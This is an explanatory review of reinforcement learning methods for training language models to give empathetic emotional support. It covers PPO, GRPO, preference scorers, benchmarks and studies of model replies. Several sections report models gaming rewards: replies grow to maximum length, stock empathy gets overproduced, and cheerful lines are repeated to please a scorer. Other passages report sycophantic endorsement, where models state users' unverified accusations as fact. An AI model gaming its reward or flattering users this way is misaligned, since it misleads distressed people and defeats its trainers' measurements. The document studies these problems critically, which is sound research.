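# Reinforcement learning for empathy in large language models: methods and known shortcomings

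## What does it mean to train a language model to be empathetic?

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next, which lets it hold a written conversation. Many people write to these models about a quarrel, a bereavement or a bad week. Researchers use reinforcement learning for empathy to try to improve the replies these people get. The model produces several replies, a scorer rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. Most of this research dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses small open models, which anyone can download and retrain.

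### Empathy and emotional support

In this literature, the seeker is the person who asks for support, and the supporter is the person or model that gives it. When researchers report that a model has become more empathetic, they almost always mean that its perceived empathy has increased. Perceived empathy is how much understanding and care the seeker, or someone who reads the conversation afterwards, judges a reply to show. A high score is not evidence that the model feels anything.

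Empathy has several parts, and a reply can show one without the others. *Facilitating Multi-turn Emotional Support Conversation with Positive Emotion Elicitation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on dialogue systems as distinguishing affective empathy (perceiving what the other person feels) from cognitive empathy (understanding their situation). *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) also uses a third kind, proactive empathy, drawing on the view in psychology that empathy includes a motive to help. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses all three and defines them fairly strictly. Under its definitions, cognitive empathy must clarify or reframe how the person seeking support sees their situation, so repeating their own words does not count. Affective empathy must recognise the feeling and acknowledge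 that it is understandable, without gushing. Proactive empathy must strengthen the person's own ability to move forward, so generic encouragement or a list of tips is not enough.

The purpose of all this is emotional support. *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* (2021) defined the task for dialogue research and limited it to the help that friends, relatives or peers give one another, excluding professional counselling. The person seeking support should be in a better state by the end of the conversation. Zhou and colleagues argue that empathy alone is not enough to achieve this. A supporter who only echoes the seeker's distress can prolong it, and one who hurries to cheer the seeker up creates distance, so the balance between the two has to shift during the conversation.

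Suppose a woman writes that she has failed her driving test for the third time and has already told her new employer she will have a licence by March. One possible reply is: "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard. Your feelings are completely valid, and I'm here for you." This is kind, but it would suit many other kinds of bad news equally well. Another is: "No wonder this third one stings more, with the job depending on it. Does the employer need you driving in March, or did you offer that date? If you offered it, it may be easier to move than it feels tonight."

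The longer reply acknowledges the feeling and ties it to its cause. It also separates the failed test from the promise, which she may have conflated, and suggests something she could do tomorrow. This kind of support is substantive because it reflects an understanding of the person's particular situation and changes how they feel, how they understand the situation or what they can do about it. Most of the research below tries to close the gap between the two replies.

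### Learning from examples

The obvious way to teach a model to reply well is to train it on examples of good replies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a conversation up to the supporter's next reply, then adjusts the model to make that reply more probable. Over thousands of examples, the model learns to write like the supporters in them. Researchers started with SFT in large part because they didn't have to define a good reply or build a way to score one. They needed only conversations, which two public collections supplied.

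*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) introduced EmpatheticDialogues, a dataset of about 25,000 conversations between pairs of crowd workers, because little public data of this kind existed. One worker starts from one of 32 emotion labels and describes and discusses a situation that fits it, while the other listens and responds. Human evaluators judged models that used this data to be more empathetic than models trained only on large amounts of internet conversation. The exchanges are short, though. In the version that *Knowledge Bridging for Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (2020) prepared, a reply averages 13.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) and follows about two earlier utterances.

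ESConv, the dataset released in 2021 with the definition of the support task, is closer to real helping. Its supporters were crowd workers with some training. According to the review *Before and After ChatGPT* (2026), support seekers completed a survey about their problem and emotions before the chat and gave feedback during and after it, and the dataset records how intense their emotion was at the end. The design follows psychologist Clara Hill's Helping Skills Theory, an account of how counsellors help. ESConv divides a conversation into exploration, comforting and action, as *FiSMiness* (2025) explains, and labels each supporter turn with one of eight strategies, such as asking a question.

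So ESConv contains a measure of whether the seeker felt better. A model trained only to imitate the supporters doesn't use this measure, so it learns to reproduce their words whether or not they helped. Zhou and colleagues criticized the first systems built on ESConv for this. Developers trained those systems to reproduce the recorded replies and strategies, and evaluated them partly by counting the words a generated reply shared with the human one. A helpful reply scores badly on this count if it uses different words, and a reply can score well by matching the tone without addressing the person's needs.

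Imitation has also worked poorly on newer models, which already write fluent sympathy before fine-tuning. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues, and its score on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, fell from 60.1 to 38.2 out of 100. They attribute the drop to noise and uneven quality in the replies. The replies' length probably contributed too, since a model that learns to write 13-token replies has little room to show insight.

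Imitating better examples does not clearly produce better replies. In *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-8B to imitate replies by GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, in a task where the reply must suit a particular user's history. On a scale from 1 to 5, one judge model's average rating fell from 3.73 to 3.63, while another's rose from 2.86 to 2.96. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point reached 3.50 with the second judge, which was not used in training. Many reinforcement learning runs still begin with a model that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example replies has already brought to a reasonable standard.

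### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of example replies. The model being trained is called the policy because it is in effect a rule for choosing what to write given the conversation so far. For each prompt, the policy produces a rollout, which may be a single reply or a whole conversation with a simulated support seeker. A reward model, here meaning anything that turns text into a number, scores the rollout. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring text more probable and low-scoring text less probable, and the cycle repeats with new rollouts. The policy can therefore find replies that nobody gave it as examples.

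A raw reward is hard to learn from because a score of 0.6 is good if replies to the same message usually earn 0.3, but bad if they usually earn 0.9. PPO and GRPO, the two algorithms that matter here, therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a rollout did than some baseline. They differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tried it on simulated robots and Atari games. It trains a second network, the value function, to estimate how much reward to expect from the current point onward, and that estimate is the baseline. PPO also limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. For each action (in a language model, each token) it takes the ratio between the action's new probability and its old one, and maximises

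min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the stated range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that setting, making a good action more probable stops improving the objective once the action is 1.2 times as probable as before, and making a bad one rarer stops helping at 0.8 times. The limit matters a good deal. On seven robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earns 0 and the best result earns 1, PPO with ε at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The same method with no limit averaged −0.39, dragged down by a very bad result on one task.

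The value function is a burden in training language models because it is usually about as large as the policy and has to learn a value for every token, although the reward tends to arrive only at the last one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which removes the value function but keeps PPO's clipping. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus that average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how widely they spread.

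Take the woman with the driving test, and suppose that the policy writes four replies to her. The rewards here are invented.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| Tips for passing the test, no acknowledgement | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Acknowledges the test and the job | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Acknowledges both and asks about the March date | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

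The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Their average is 0.05, and the square root of that, 0.22, is the standard deviation. Dividing each distance by the unrounded standard deviation gives the last column. Training then makes the two lower-scoring replies less probable and the two higher-scoring ones more probable, with the strongest effect on the lowest and highest.

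This arithmetic has consequences for empathy training. Rewards of 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 would produce the same advantages, so a scorer's slight preference can change the policy as much as a strong one. If all four replies earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If all four are bad but their rewards differ, GRPO still reinforces the one with the highest reward. In the basic version, every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage, so a stock opening phrase becomes more probable along with the good question that follows it.

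More samples make the group average a steadier baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO runs often use far more samples per prompt than other methods. But GRPO saves the memory a value network would occupy, which helps explain its appeal to teams with modest hardware.

When applied to language models, both algorithms usually include a further restraint, the KL penalty. It grows as the policy's word probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference copy, usually the model from the start of reinforcement learning. The penalty is meant to keep the policy from learning to produce bad text that the reward model scores highly.

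### Why the reward is somebody's judgement

In mathematics, the reward can be as simple as a program giving the model a point when its final answer matches the known one. Huang and colleagues call empathetic dialogue "non-verifiable" because a message from someone in distress has no single correct reply. The woman with the driving test might welcome the question about March, or she might want sympathy first and find the question irritating, and her message doesn't show which.

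A person's response reveals only a little about whether a reply helped them. Zhang and colleagues note that text gives only weak signs of a person's state, that what the person wants can change during the conversation, and that an apparent improvement may hide a problem that remains. People in distress also avoid, deny and resist. A series of replies can each look supportive yet drift away from what the person needed, and scoring each reply separately will miss this.

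Researchers have therefore replaced the answer key with a judgement from one of three sources. The oldest is a trained scorer, a model that has learned from human ratings to predict how a person would rate a reply. The second is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies as judge, as in PERM. The third is a simulated user, where a language model plays a person seeking support, with a personality and a problem, and scores how that character feels after each reply. RLVER, a method from 2025, uses that score as the reward. The policy learns whatever standard of empathy the reward source applies, including any gaps in it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a metric that is easy to exploit leads models to overproduce templated or exaggerated empathy.

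### Three tests

Three tests recur across the experiments. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, the Sentient Benchmark, which is built from 100 supportive conversations. In each, a language model plays a person seeking support, with a persona, a background, a goal and a hidden intention, and updates an emotion score after every reply from the model being tested. The final score, from 0 to 100, is that model's result.

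EQ-Bench 3 gives the model transcripts to analyse and role-plays, such as a workplace conflict or a parenting problem. A judge model, by default Claude Sonnet 3.7, marks the results against a rubric, and EQ-Bench scales the marks to a score out of 100. The judge can also compare two models' transcripts on points such as depth of insight and whether the reply validates or challenges as the scene requires. EQ-Bench's public leaderboard ranks models by these comparisons.

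EMPA starts each simulated seeker with a deficit of cognitive, affective and proactive support, and with some resistance to help. A judge follows the conversation turn by turn, and the result reflects whether the replies moved the seeker in the needed direction, how far in total, and how steadily.

A language model does the scoring in all three, and the scores depend heavily on which model is used. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.1 on EQ-Bench 3 before any empathy training. When Huang and colleagues tested it, it scored 42.5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, 43.4 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 32.1 with GPT-5.5. A trained model's score therefore needs to be compared with the score the same judge gave the model before training.

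## Where does emotional support from language models fall short?

Much of the evidence on how people rate language models conflicts with Wang and colleagues' starting claim that the models "often fail to provide substantive emotional support". When people compare one reply from a model with one from a human, they usually find the model's more empathic, even if the human is a trained professional.

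### High ratings for single replies

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 participants. The participants read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from GPT-4 and one from a person, and rated both replies for compassion on a scale from 1 to 5. In the third experiment, where the human replies came from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 and the volunteers 3.47. GPT-4's lead fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when participants were told whether GPT-4 or a person had written each reply.

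The comparison was a little unfair to the volunteers. Only five of them supplied replies, and they had to write them, although they are trained to help people by telephone. The raters were also judging replies to other people's problems.

Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, moved raters closer to the seeker's position by asking 431 people to read a case of online harassment and then rate replies from GPT-4o, laypeople and mental health professionals. GPT-4o averaged 5.25 for emotional validation, against 4.07 for the professionals. The gap was wider for action orientation, which is how far a reply affirms the person's ability to act (5.22 against 3.61). The raters were still responding to a scenario rather than to harassment they were living through.

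*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two on empathy. Thirteen favoured the chatbots, and both exceptions came from dermatology.

The gap may exist partly because people don't always express the empathy they feel. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), 968 participants tried to support a model that was playing someone with realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it. A model that reliably puts sympathy into words will score higher than they do on ratings of written sympathy. According to the same paper, people feel less heard when they believe a reply came from an AI.

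Models are good at writing a message that reads as caring, but a rating of one message can't measure whether the next would repeat it or whether the advice was useful. Finding out whether people feel better weeks later requires trials.

### Sympathy from a template

Readers seem to rate language models' replies highly partly because the replies follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) broke replies to support-seeking Reddit posts into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling or giving advice. In their first study, readers rated GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 between 4.14 and 4.20 for empathy, compared with 3.71 for human writers with a background in psychology.

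The models' replies had a similar structure. A typical reply may open with an expression of feeling ("I'm so sorry to hear that"), then alternates paraphrase and validation, perhaps adds some encouragement, and moves on to advice and information. This opening pattern matched 88–92% of each model's replies and 61% of the human ones. A longer version of the template matched 83–90% of model replies and covered most of the text in those replies. In a held-out sample, it matched 60–83% of replies. The newer models in the second study (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3) used much the same tactics as the older ones.

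A reply can follow a fixed order of tactics and still have substance. "No wonder this third one stings more, with the job depending on it" is validation plus paraphrase, but it fits only the woman who failed her driving test. However, model replies also repeat wording. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how models accommodate their users, found that the most common word pairs appeared much more often in model replies than in human ones. Users can't notice this from a single reply, but those who come back every evening probably will.

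Purohit and Heuer (2026), in *A Conditional Companion*, interviewed 20 regular chatbot users in the UK with diagnosed conditions such as depression and anxiety. Most used ChatGPT, and most used a chatbot at least once a day. One woman called the experience "superficial" and "ephemeral" compared with therapy, where somebody gradually pieces a person together. Another said she never came away feeling more positive, only neutral, because the model gave her information and left it to her to change how she felt.

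Others described substantive help. One man said ChatGPT broke down his stress step by step and explained how to deal with it. Another, who was worried about work, said it led him to consider talking to his manager. The interviews can't show how common either experience is. They also identify products but not model versions, so it is hard to tell which complaints a later release has fixed. The sample did not include people who had given up on chatbots.

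### Advice before questions, and needs misread

In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, 96% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies contained advice, as did 89% of Llama 3.1's and 99% of Qwen2.5's. Human writers gave advice nearly as often (89%). More notably, the models rarely asked questions first. Only 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama 3.1's and about 1% of Qwen2.5's contained any.

The newer models gave advice less often. Advice appeared in 55% of replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and in 81% of replies from Qwen3. Some of that drop may come from differences in method, since the second study used different posts and relied on a language model instead of people to label the tactics. All six models are now old.

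Models also give a lot of advice at once. Bergner and colleagues counted 5.6 distinct coping strategies in the average model reply and 1.3 in the average human one. Raters liked this, at least when the trouble was hypothetical. But some of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed found long replies overwhelming when they were anxious. One complained that ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind", whereas a clinician would begin with a questionnaire. A woman who used ChatGPT heavily after giving birth said she had mostly wanted to say how she felt rather than get a solution.

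*ELEPHANT* includes worse misreadings of what a person needs. In one case, a person's parents had prevented them from showering, and the model offered general hygiene tips. In two relationship cases, human replies pointed out that the relationship was toxic, while the model encouraged the writer to be more accepting of the boyfriend's behaviour. The model had been instructed to challenge the user's premises, so these cases do not show how often models fail like this by default. They do show that trying to make a model less agreeable can make it miss the user's problem or shift blame onto the person asking for help.

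A model can also respond to a need the user doesn't have. To illustrate their method, Wang and colleagues invent a mother, Emily, who writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. She is secretly exhausted, so she dislikes a cheerful stock reply and is touched by one that calls such moments "a little bittersweet". But her message doesn't mention exhaustion, and a real mother who sent it might simply have been enjoying the quiet.

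### Later turns and emergencies

Most of this evidence concerns a first reply. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as a conversation continues, using two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Phi-3-mini. They ran each model in three forms: unmodified, with a system prompt (instructions at the start of the conversation) about empathy, and with an adapter (a small set of extra weights) that they had fine-tuned on empathetic conversations.

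On distressing and personal topics, Llama-3 scored 0.27 out of 1 unmodified, 0.66 with the system prompt and 0.87 with the adapter. The researchers then compared conversations of 2, 6 and 10 turns. As conversations grew longer, empathy declined most in the unmodified models and least with the adapter, and the system prompt became much less effective. They attribute this to the instructions becoming a small part of a long text, and to each less empathetic reply becoming part of the text the model continues. In one example, a person with a cancer diagnosis asks how a type of immunotherapy works after several sympathetic exchanges. The unmodified model gives technical details and a reminder to consult a healthcare provider.

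Two things weaken this result. The scorers had learned the same patterns of empathy that the adapter was trained to produce, which favours the adapter. Also, a person who asks how a drug works may want a factual explanation. The study gives good reason to test empathy over many turns, but it doesn't establish that today's much larger models lose empathy in the same way. Supporters can also fail by making the same supportive move turn after turn, which researchers call tactic stickiness.

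The most serious failures involve people at risk. Wang and colleagues cite Moore and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that leading models respond inappropriately to vulnerable people. Moore and colleagues argued that models can't safely replace mental health providers because they express stigma about mental health conditions and respond inappropriately. The 2025 paper can't establish how the models of late 2026 behave, and neither can high empathy ratings, because a reply can sound kind and still be dangerous.

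Most of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed used chatbots for everyday worries and said they would want a human in a crisis. One woman said that when she told the chatbot she was very low, it told her to call her doctor, which she found very helpful.

### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

The best evidence on a more recent model comes from *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), whose September 2026 version examines GPT-5.6 Luna. The study used 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once as the writer's close friend and once as their licensed therapist. Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviours and graded the strength of each one found from 1 to 4.

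Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which measures rise and fall together, sorted the nine behaviours into three groups:

- Soothe covers validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth.
- Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology of a reaction, and contradicting the person's verdict about who is to blame.
- Endorse covers stating the person's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing with their verdict about blame, and raising the emotional temperature.

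Suppose the woman with the driving test had written that the examiner failed her out of spite. Telling her that anyone would be upset after a third failure is soothing. Suggesting that the examiner may mark everyone strictly is reframing. Telling her "He clearly had it in for you" is endorsing, because it affirms her explanation when neither she nor the model knows whether it is true. Validation and endorsement are easy to confuse because both sound supportive, but a reply can validate her feelings without accepting her account of what happened. Across the replies, Soothe and Endorse had a correlation of only 0.04, so how comforting a reply was did almost nothing to predict whether it also endorsed.

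Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80–93% of replies, each reframing behaviour in 68–85%, and each endorsing behaviour in 19–40%. On most posts, GPT-5.6 gave the writer another way to look at the problem, which is evidence against the blanket claim that models offer only empty comfort. But these figures don't measure how good the reframing was, because the judges were told to record what a reply did and ignore how well it suited the situation.

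The friend and therapist prompts changed the mixture. The table gives the change, in standard deviations, from the replies written with no special instruction.

| Prompt | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The friend and therapist prompts both made the replies more soothing, but the friend prompt increased endorsing while the therapist prompt reduced it. Most of these shifts were small, and the friend prompt barely affected reframing. The gap in endorsing between the two prompts grew to 0.43 standard deviations when the researchers adjusted for reply length, so longer replies don't explain it.

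Compared with therapist replies, friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely to state the writer's interpretation as fact and 7 points more likely to agree with the writer's moral verdict. They were no more likely to intensify the emotion. Replies to venting posts soothed and endorsed more than replies to requests for advice, and the gap between friend and therapist replies was wider for venting posts.

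The effects went in the same directions with an earlier model, GPT-5.3, so the pattern isn't limited to one release. The friend prompt increased endorsing more with GPT-5.3 than with the newer model, but the researchers also changed the prompts' wording between the two tests, so the smaller effect may not be due to the change in model.

Chi and colleagues then tested whether people notice these behaviours. Two raters with clinical training coded 60 of the replies, and 94 American adults without such training each read one post with its three replies. The trained raters agreed on 30 instances of endorsing behaviour, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of them (60%). The lay raters did better with soothing (86%) and slightly better with reframing (67%). They rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

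With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Endorsement is hard for experts to identify too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two trained raters reached 0.80 for Soothe but only 0.40 for Endorse. But both raters had marked all 30 instances, so these were presumably among the clearer cases, and the lay majority still missed 12 of them.

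The study also does not show that endorsement harmed anyone, since it covers only first replies and did not measure how the writers felt afterwards. Endorsement is sometimes right. For example, a person whose landlord has illegally kept a deposit may need to hear that the landlord is in the wrong. Endorsement becomes a problem when a model treats one side's guess as fact.

### What a reward has to pick up

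A reward that checks whether a reply contains the usual supportive moves would teach a current model very little. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that GPT-4o already paraphrased in 99% of its replies and validated feelings in 96%. Under GRPO, a criterion that every reply meets has no effect. The scorer has to distinguish validation that fits this person from validation that would fit anybody, so it needs detailed information about the person's situation. It also shouldn't reward the model for inventing hidden feelings.

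Asking ordinary people which reply they prefer won't limit endorsement, because they often don't notice it. Their preferences could even encourage it. If a scorer learned even a slight preference for the friend's manner, GRPO could amplify that preference, and endorsement might increase along with warmth. Validation and endorsement therefore need separate scores. Penalizing all agreement would be a poor substitute, because some people are right about what happened to them, and the hygiene tips in *ELEPHANT* show how badly forced disagreement can go.

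Using a language model as the scorer can also distort the results. Bergner and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well replies took the other person's perspective, and it placed the models about 4 standard deviations above the professionals. Human raters, who saw a sample of the replies, also placed GPT-4o above the professionals, but by only about half a standard deviation. A scorer that so strongly favours the way models already write may not help much in finding what they do badly.

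Timing is harder to reward than content. A supporter's good question helps only a turn later, once the seeker has answered and the supporter can fit the advice to the answer. Scoring each reply alone will tend to favour a reply with five suggestions over one that asks a question. Fading and repetition also can't be seen in a single reply. A reward meant to correct any of these problems has to cover more of the conversation.

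It would also help to learn from the seeker whether the support worked. In *REDDITESS*, Alghamdi, Kumarage and colleagues (2025) argue that empathy alone is too narrow a standard, because people in distress also value guidance and ways of coping. They labelled about 8,500 human comments on mental health posts as effective or ineffective, using the original poster's replies and later edits and the community's votes. Human annotators agreed with 95% of the "effective" labels but only 27% of the "ineffective" ones. So thanks from the seeker are fairly good evidence that a comment helped, but a comment may well have helped even if the seeker said nothing. Thanks can also mislead, because people may be just as grateful to someone who told them what they wanted to hear.

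Rewards for emotional support shouldn't add safety to warmth and insight in a single score, because a high score for warmth can then offset a low one for safety, and training will sometimes produce replies that are warm but dangerous. A reply that puts someone at risk should score badly however kind it sounds.

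## How can a scorer trained on human ratings supply the reward?

A training run can produce hundreds of thousands of replies, far more than people could rate. A scorer can learn from human ratings of a few thousand replies and then rate every reply the policy writes.

### Editing the replies of peer supporters

In *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021), Sharma, Lin and colleagues used this approach to improve replies that people had already written. Their model, PARTNER, edits posts from TalkLife, a platform where people with mental health problems support one another. They chose editing over writing from scratch because they wanted to help human supporters, not replace them. In one example, a supporter tells someone who has lost a puppy, "I am there for you." PARTNER inserts "I know how heartbreaking this must have been" before that sentence.

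The policy builds on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It reads the seeker's post and two sentences of the reply at a time, writes a candidate sentence, and picks one of six actions: insert the sentence at one of three positions, replace either existing sentence, or stop. The reward for an edit is

1.0 × empathy gain + 10 × fluency + 0.1 × coherence + 0.1 × specificity.

The empathy gain is the edited reply's empathy score minus the original's. The scorer is a classifier from the group's earlier work and is about 80% accurate. It gives 0 to 2 points for each of three things: expressing warmth or compassion, showing an understanding of the seeker's feelings and experiences, and asking about them. Fluency is the typical probability that an ordinary language model gives each word of the reply. Coherence measures how well the new sentence fits the sentences around it.

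The specificity reward is meant to stop the policy from adding "That must have been really hard for you" to every reply. It favors a reply that is likely given the seeker's post and from which another model could predict that post. A stock phrase makes that prediction hard because it reveals little about what the seeker wrote.

The weights partly make up for differences in scale. PARTNER's average fluency was about 0.14, which becomes 1.4 after weighting, close to its average empathy gain of 1.64.

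That gain was more than double the 0.75 that the same model achieved before reinforcement learning. But the classifier that measured the gain also supplied the reward, so some of the gain may reflect the classifier's quirks. In a separate check, graduate students in clinical psychology found PARTNER's edits more empathic and more specific than those of four other systems, though they preferred rewrites by people with clinical training 80–90% of the time.

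Removing the specificity reward barely changed the automatic measure of specificity (0.9045 against 0.9052). Reinforcement learning made the edits less varied, with the proportion of distinct word pairs falling from 0.42 to 0.38.

### Two more early rewards

Zhou and colleagues moved from single posts to the conversations in ESConv. They rewarded their model, SUPPORTER, for bringing more positive emotion into the conversation as it progressed, and for staying coherent with what the seeker had said and would say next. An off-the-shelf emotion classifier with 66% accuracy measured the positivity. Cheerful text can score well on such a measure without helping anyone. An older system came second on it partly by repeating lines such as "I am glad I could help you". Still, three crowd workers who chatted with the models about 100 situations preferred SUPPORTER to a similar model trained by imitation,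 by 56.5% to 30.4%. Zhou and colleagues thought a reward model trained on human feedback would be better, and that a larger one would be harder to overfit.

In *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024) rewarded a reply for matching the empathy level of the human reply in EmpatheticDialogues. They trained three scorers, one for each quality that PARTNER's classifier scores, on 3,084 Reddit exchanges labelled by trained crowd workers. Human raters gave the resulting 220-million-parameter model 3.73 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.20 for a fine-tuned Llama 3 and 4.19 for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Because the reward depends on matching the human reply, the policy loses reward for asking a question, even a useful one, if the human listener didn't ask one.

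### Learning from pairs of replies

People often find it easier to say which of two replies is better than to give each a mark. Most preference reward models learn from such choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The scorer is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training minimises −log P for each pair, where P is the probability the formula gives to the judge's choice.

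Suppose a judge compares two replies to the woman who failed her driving test and prefers the one that asks about the March date to the one that offers stock sympathy. If the scorer gives them 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were reversed, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would make a larger correction. If the preferred reply scored 2 points higher than the other, P would be 0.88 and the loss only 0.13.

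Once trained, the scorer can give a number to any single reply, which is what reinforcement learning needs. But only the differences between scores matter. Adding 5 to both scores in the example would change nothing, so 1.2 isn't good or bad in itself. The label also records which reply won, but not why. If the winning replies also tend to be longer, the scorer can predict most choices by favouring longer ones.

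### Therapists' principles and GPT-4o's judgements

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, applied this method to counselling. Working with professors of social work and psychiatry, they wrote seven principles for a good reply:

- empathy
- relevance to the client's situation
- clarity
- avoiding harm
- encouraging self-exploration
- supporting autonomy
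- suiting the client's readiness to change

They then collected 26,483 messages from people describing their problems and had four models, drawn from a pool of 20, reply to each.

GPT-4o, rather than a therapist, scored each reply from 1 to 5 on every principle, and the researchers kept pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point. This produced PsychoCounsel-Preference, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs. Two therapists checked 200 of them. One agreed with GPT-4o's choice in 184 cases and the other in 170, and they agreed with each other in 174.

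The scorer trained on these pairs agreed with GPT-4o's choice in about 98% of test pairs. This is well above the 87% agreement between the two therapists, so the scorer matches GPT-4o's interpretation of the principles more closely than the therapists match each other's.

The researchers trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO) instead of PPO or GRPO. DPO makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without needing a scorer. Their best version still used the scorer to create new pairs. The policy wrote eight replies to each message, the scorer ranked them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The table shows how often the resulting replies beat GPT-4o's.

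| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | No length limit | Length similar to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 18.5% |
| DPO on the original pairs | 72.9% | 49.3% |
| DPO on new pairs ranked by the scorer | 87.0% | 77.0% |

The 87% is the share of test messages for which GPT-4o, applying the seven principles, preferred the trained model's reply to its own. Each comparison covers a single reply to a single message, and the person who wrote the message did not judge the replies. A high win rate is partly to be expected, because the same judge and principles produced the training labels. The rate fell ten points when the replies were similar in length, which suggests that length also accounted for some of it.

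The therapists' own comparisons support the result. They agreed with GPT-4o in 82.5% of 200 cases and clearly preferred the trained model, especially for encouraging self-exploration. Without a length limit, they preferred GPT-4o for clarity in 80% of cases, but that preference reversed when the responses were similar in length.

The principles can miss a possible need for medical assessment. In one published example, a client fears that relatives will kill them and that someone has tampered with their food. Zhang and colleagues present the trained model's reply as better than GPT-4o's because it acknowledges the fear in more detail and invites the client to explore it. The trained model's reply also sensibly asks about other symptoms, but neither reply suggests a medical assessment. The researchers intend such replies as drafts for therapists, who could add that advice.

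### A single number or a written judgement

A scorer can also explain its choice before making it. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs while training a companion chatbot from Qwen3-32B, an open model. They were wary of asking people to judge which reply would suit somebody else, because raters tend to favour what they would want themselves. Instead, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer from each conversation what the user needed and write five replies of graded quality. The conversation's annotator checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies, and the researchers paired the best versions with worse ones to train the scorer.

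This empathy scorer writes an assessment of the user, reasons about whether a reply suits them, and judges whether the reply is better than a reference reply of middling quality from Gemini. The policy receives a reward of 1 if its reply is judged better and 0 if it is judged worse.

A separate scorer rewards replies that read as if a person wrote them. It was trained for this task because Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell human from machine text only 42–51% of the time. One version of the scorer received only the reply, while another also received the conversation.

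For comparison, the researchers trained WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter model that outputs a single number, on the same empathy pairs. In the table, the harder test for the empathy scorers uses pairs with replies from an unfamiliar model, while the harder test for the humanlikeness scorers uses hand-picked deceptive replies.

| Scorer | Accuracy, standard test | Accuracy, harder test | Effect on the policy |
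|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy, single number | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length |
| Empathy, written judgement | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily |
| Humanlikeness, reply only | 90.8% | 90.6% | Natural wording, poor logic |
| Humanlikeness, with conversation | 89.5% | 31.3% | Natural and more coherent replies |

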